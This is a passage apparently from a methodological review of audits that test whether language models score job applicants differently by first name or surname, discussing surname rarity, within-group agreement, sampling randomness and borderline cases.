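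Results for one model, Qwen 3.7 Max, hint that rare surnames may lower scores more than common ones. Compared with the same profiles without a name, the model scored applicants 2.74 points lower with an elite surname, 3.28 points lower with a common one and 5.81 points lower with a rare one. Abdullah X interprets these drops as a general effect of including a name. The larger drop for rare surnames comes from fewer profiles, and a comparison with nameless profiles does not show whether rare and common surnames differ reliably from each other. The study also did not separate the effect of rarity from that of tokenization.

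### Why these results do not measure agreement on Social IQa

A callback gap compares groups, whereas agreement compares people within one group, so a model with no gap can still have low agreement.

In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, the share of pairs with different answers is closer to one minus agreement. But each pair contains names from two groups, and no two candidates of the same race and gender share a profile, so the published design cannot show how consistently a model treats names within a group. Agreement by chance is also higher than on Social IQa because there are only two possible answers.

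Unlike BERT with a fixed output layer, many chat models can give different answers to the same question. This adds a source of disagreement that the fine-tuned models did not have. Morla and colleagues found that Claude Haiku returned the same score on only 34.8 percent of repeated identical calls. Any agreement score for such a model would need to be compared with how often it repeats its answer for the same name. With its randomness setting at zero, Llama 3.1 8B repeated its yes-or-no decision 99.5 percent of the time. If it was similarly stable in the hiring audit, which used the same setting, random variation explains little of its 15.2 percent disagreement there.

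An audit with more borderline cases will usually find more disagreement, even with the same model and names. In the same benchmark, Haiku advanced 99.3 percent of clearly strong job candidates, 50.7 percent of borderline ones and 0.2 percent of clearly weak ones, so names could change few decisions about the strong and weak candidates.

Social IQa questions also have correct answers, which salary estimates and applicant scores usually lack. Open-ended replies are even harder to compare. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied how a chatbot responds to users with different names. Counting agreement between such replies would first require deciding which differently worded replies count as the same answer.

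Most importantly, the audits use names such as Greg, Emily, Lakisha and Jamal, which are all far more common than Andrine or Windfield. Most of the audits also attach a surname, which gives more information about the person. Small gaps between groups in these audits do not show that current models treat very rare first names consistently.
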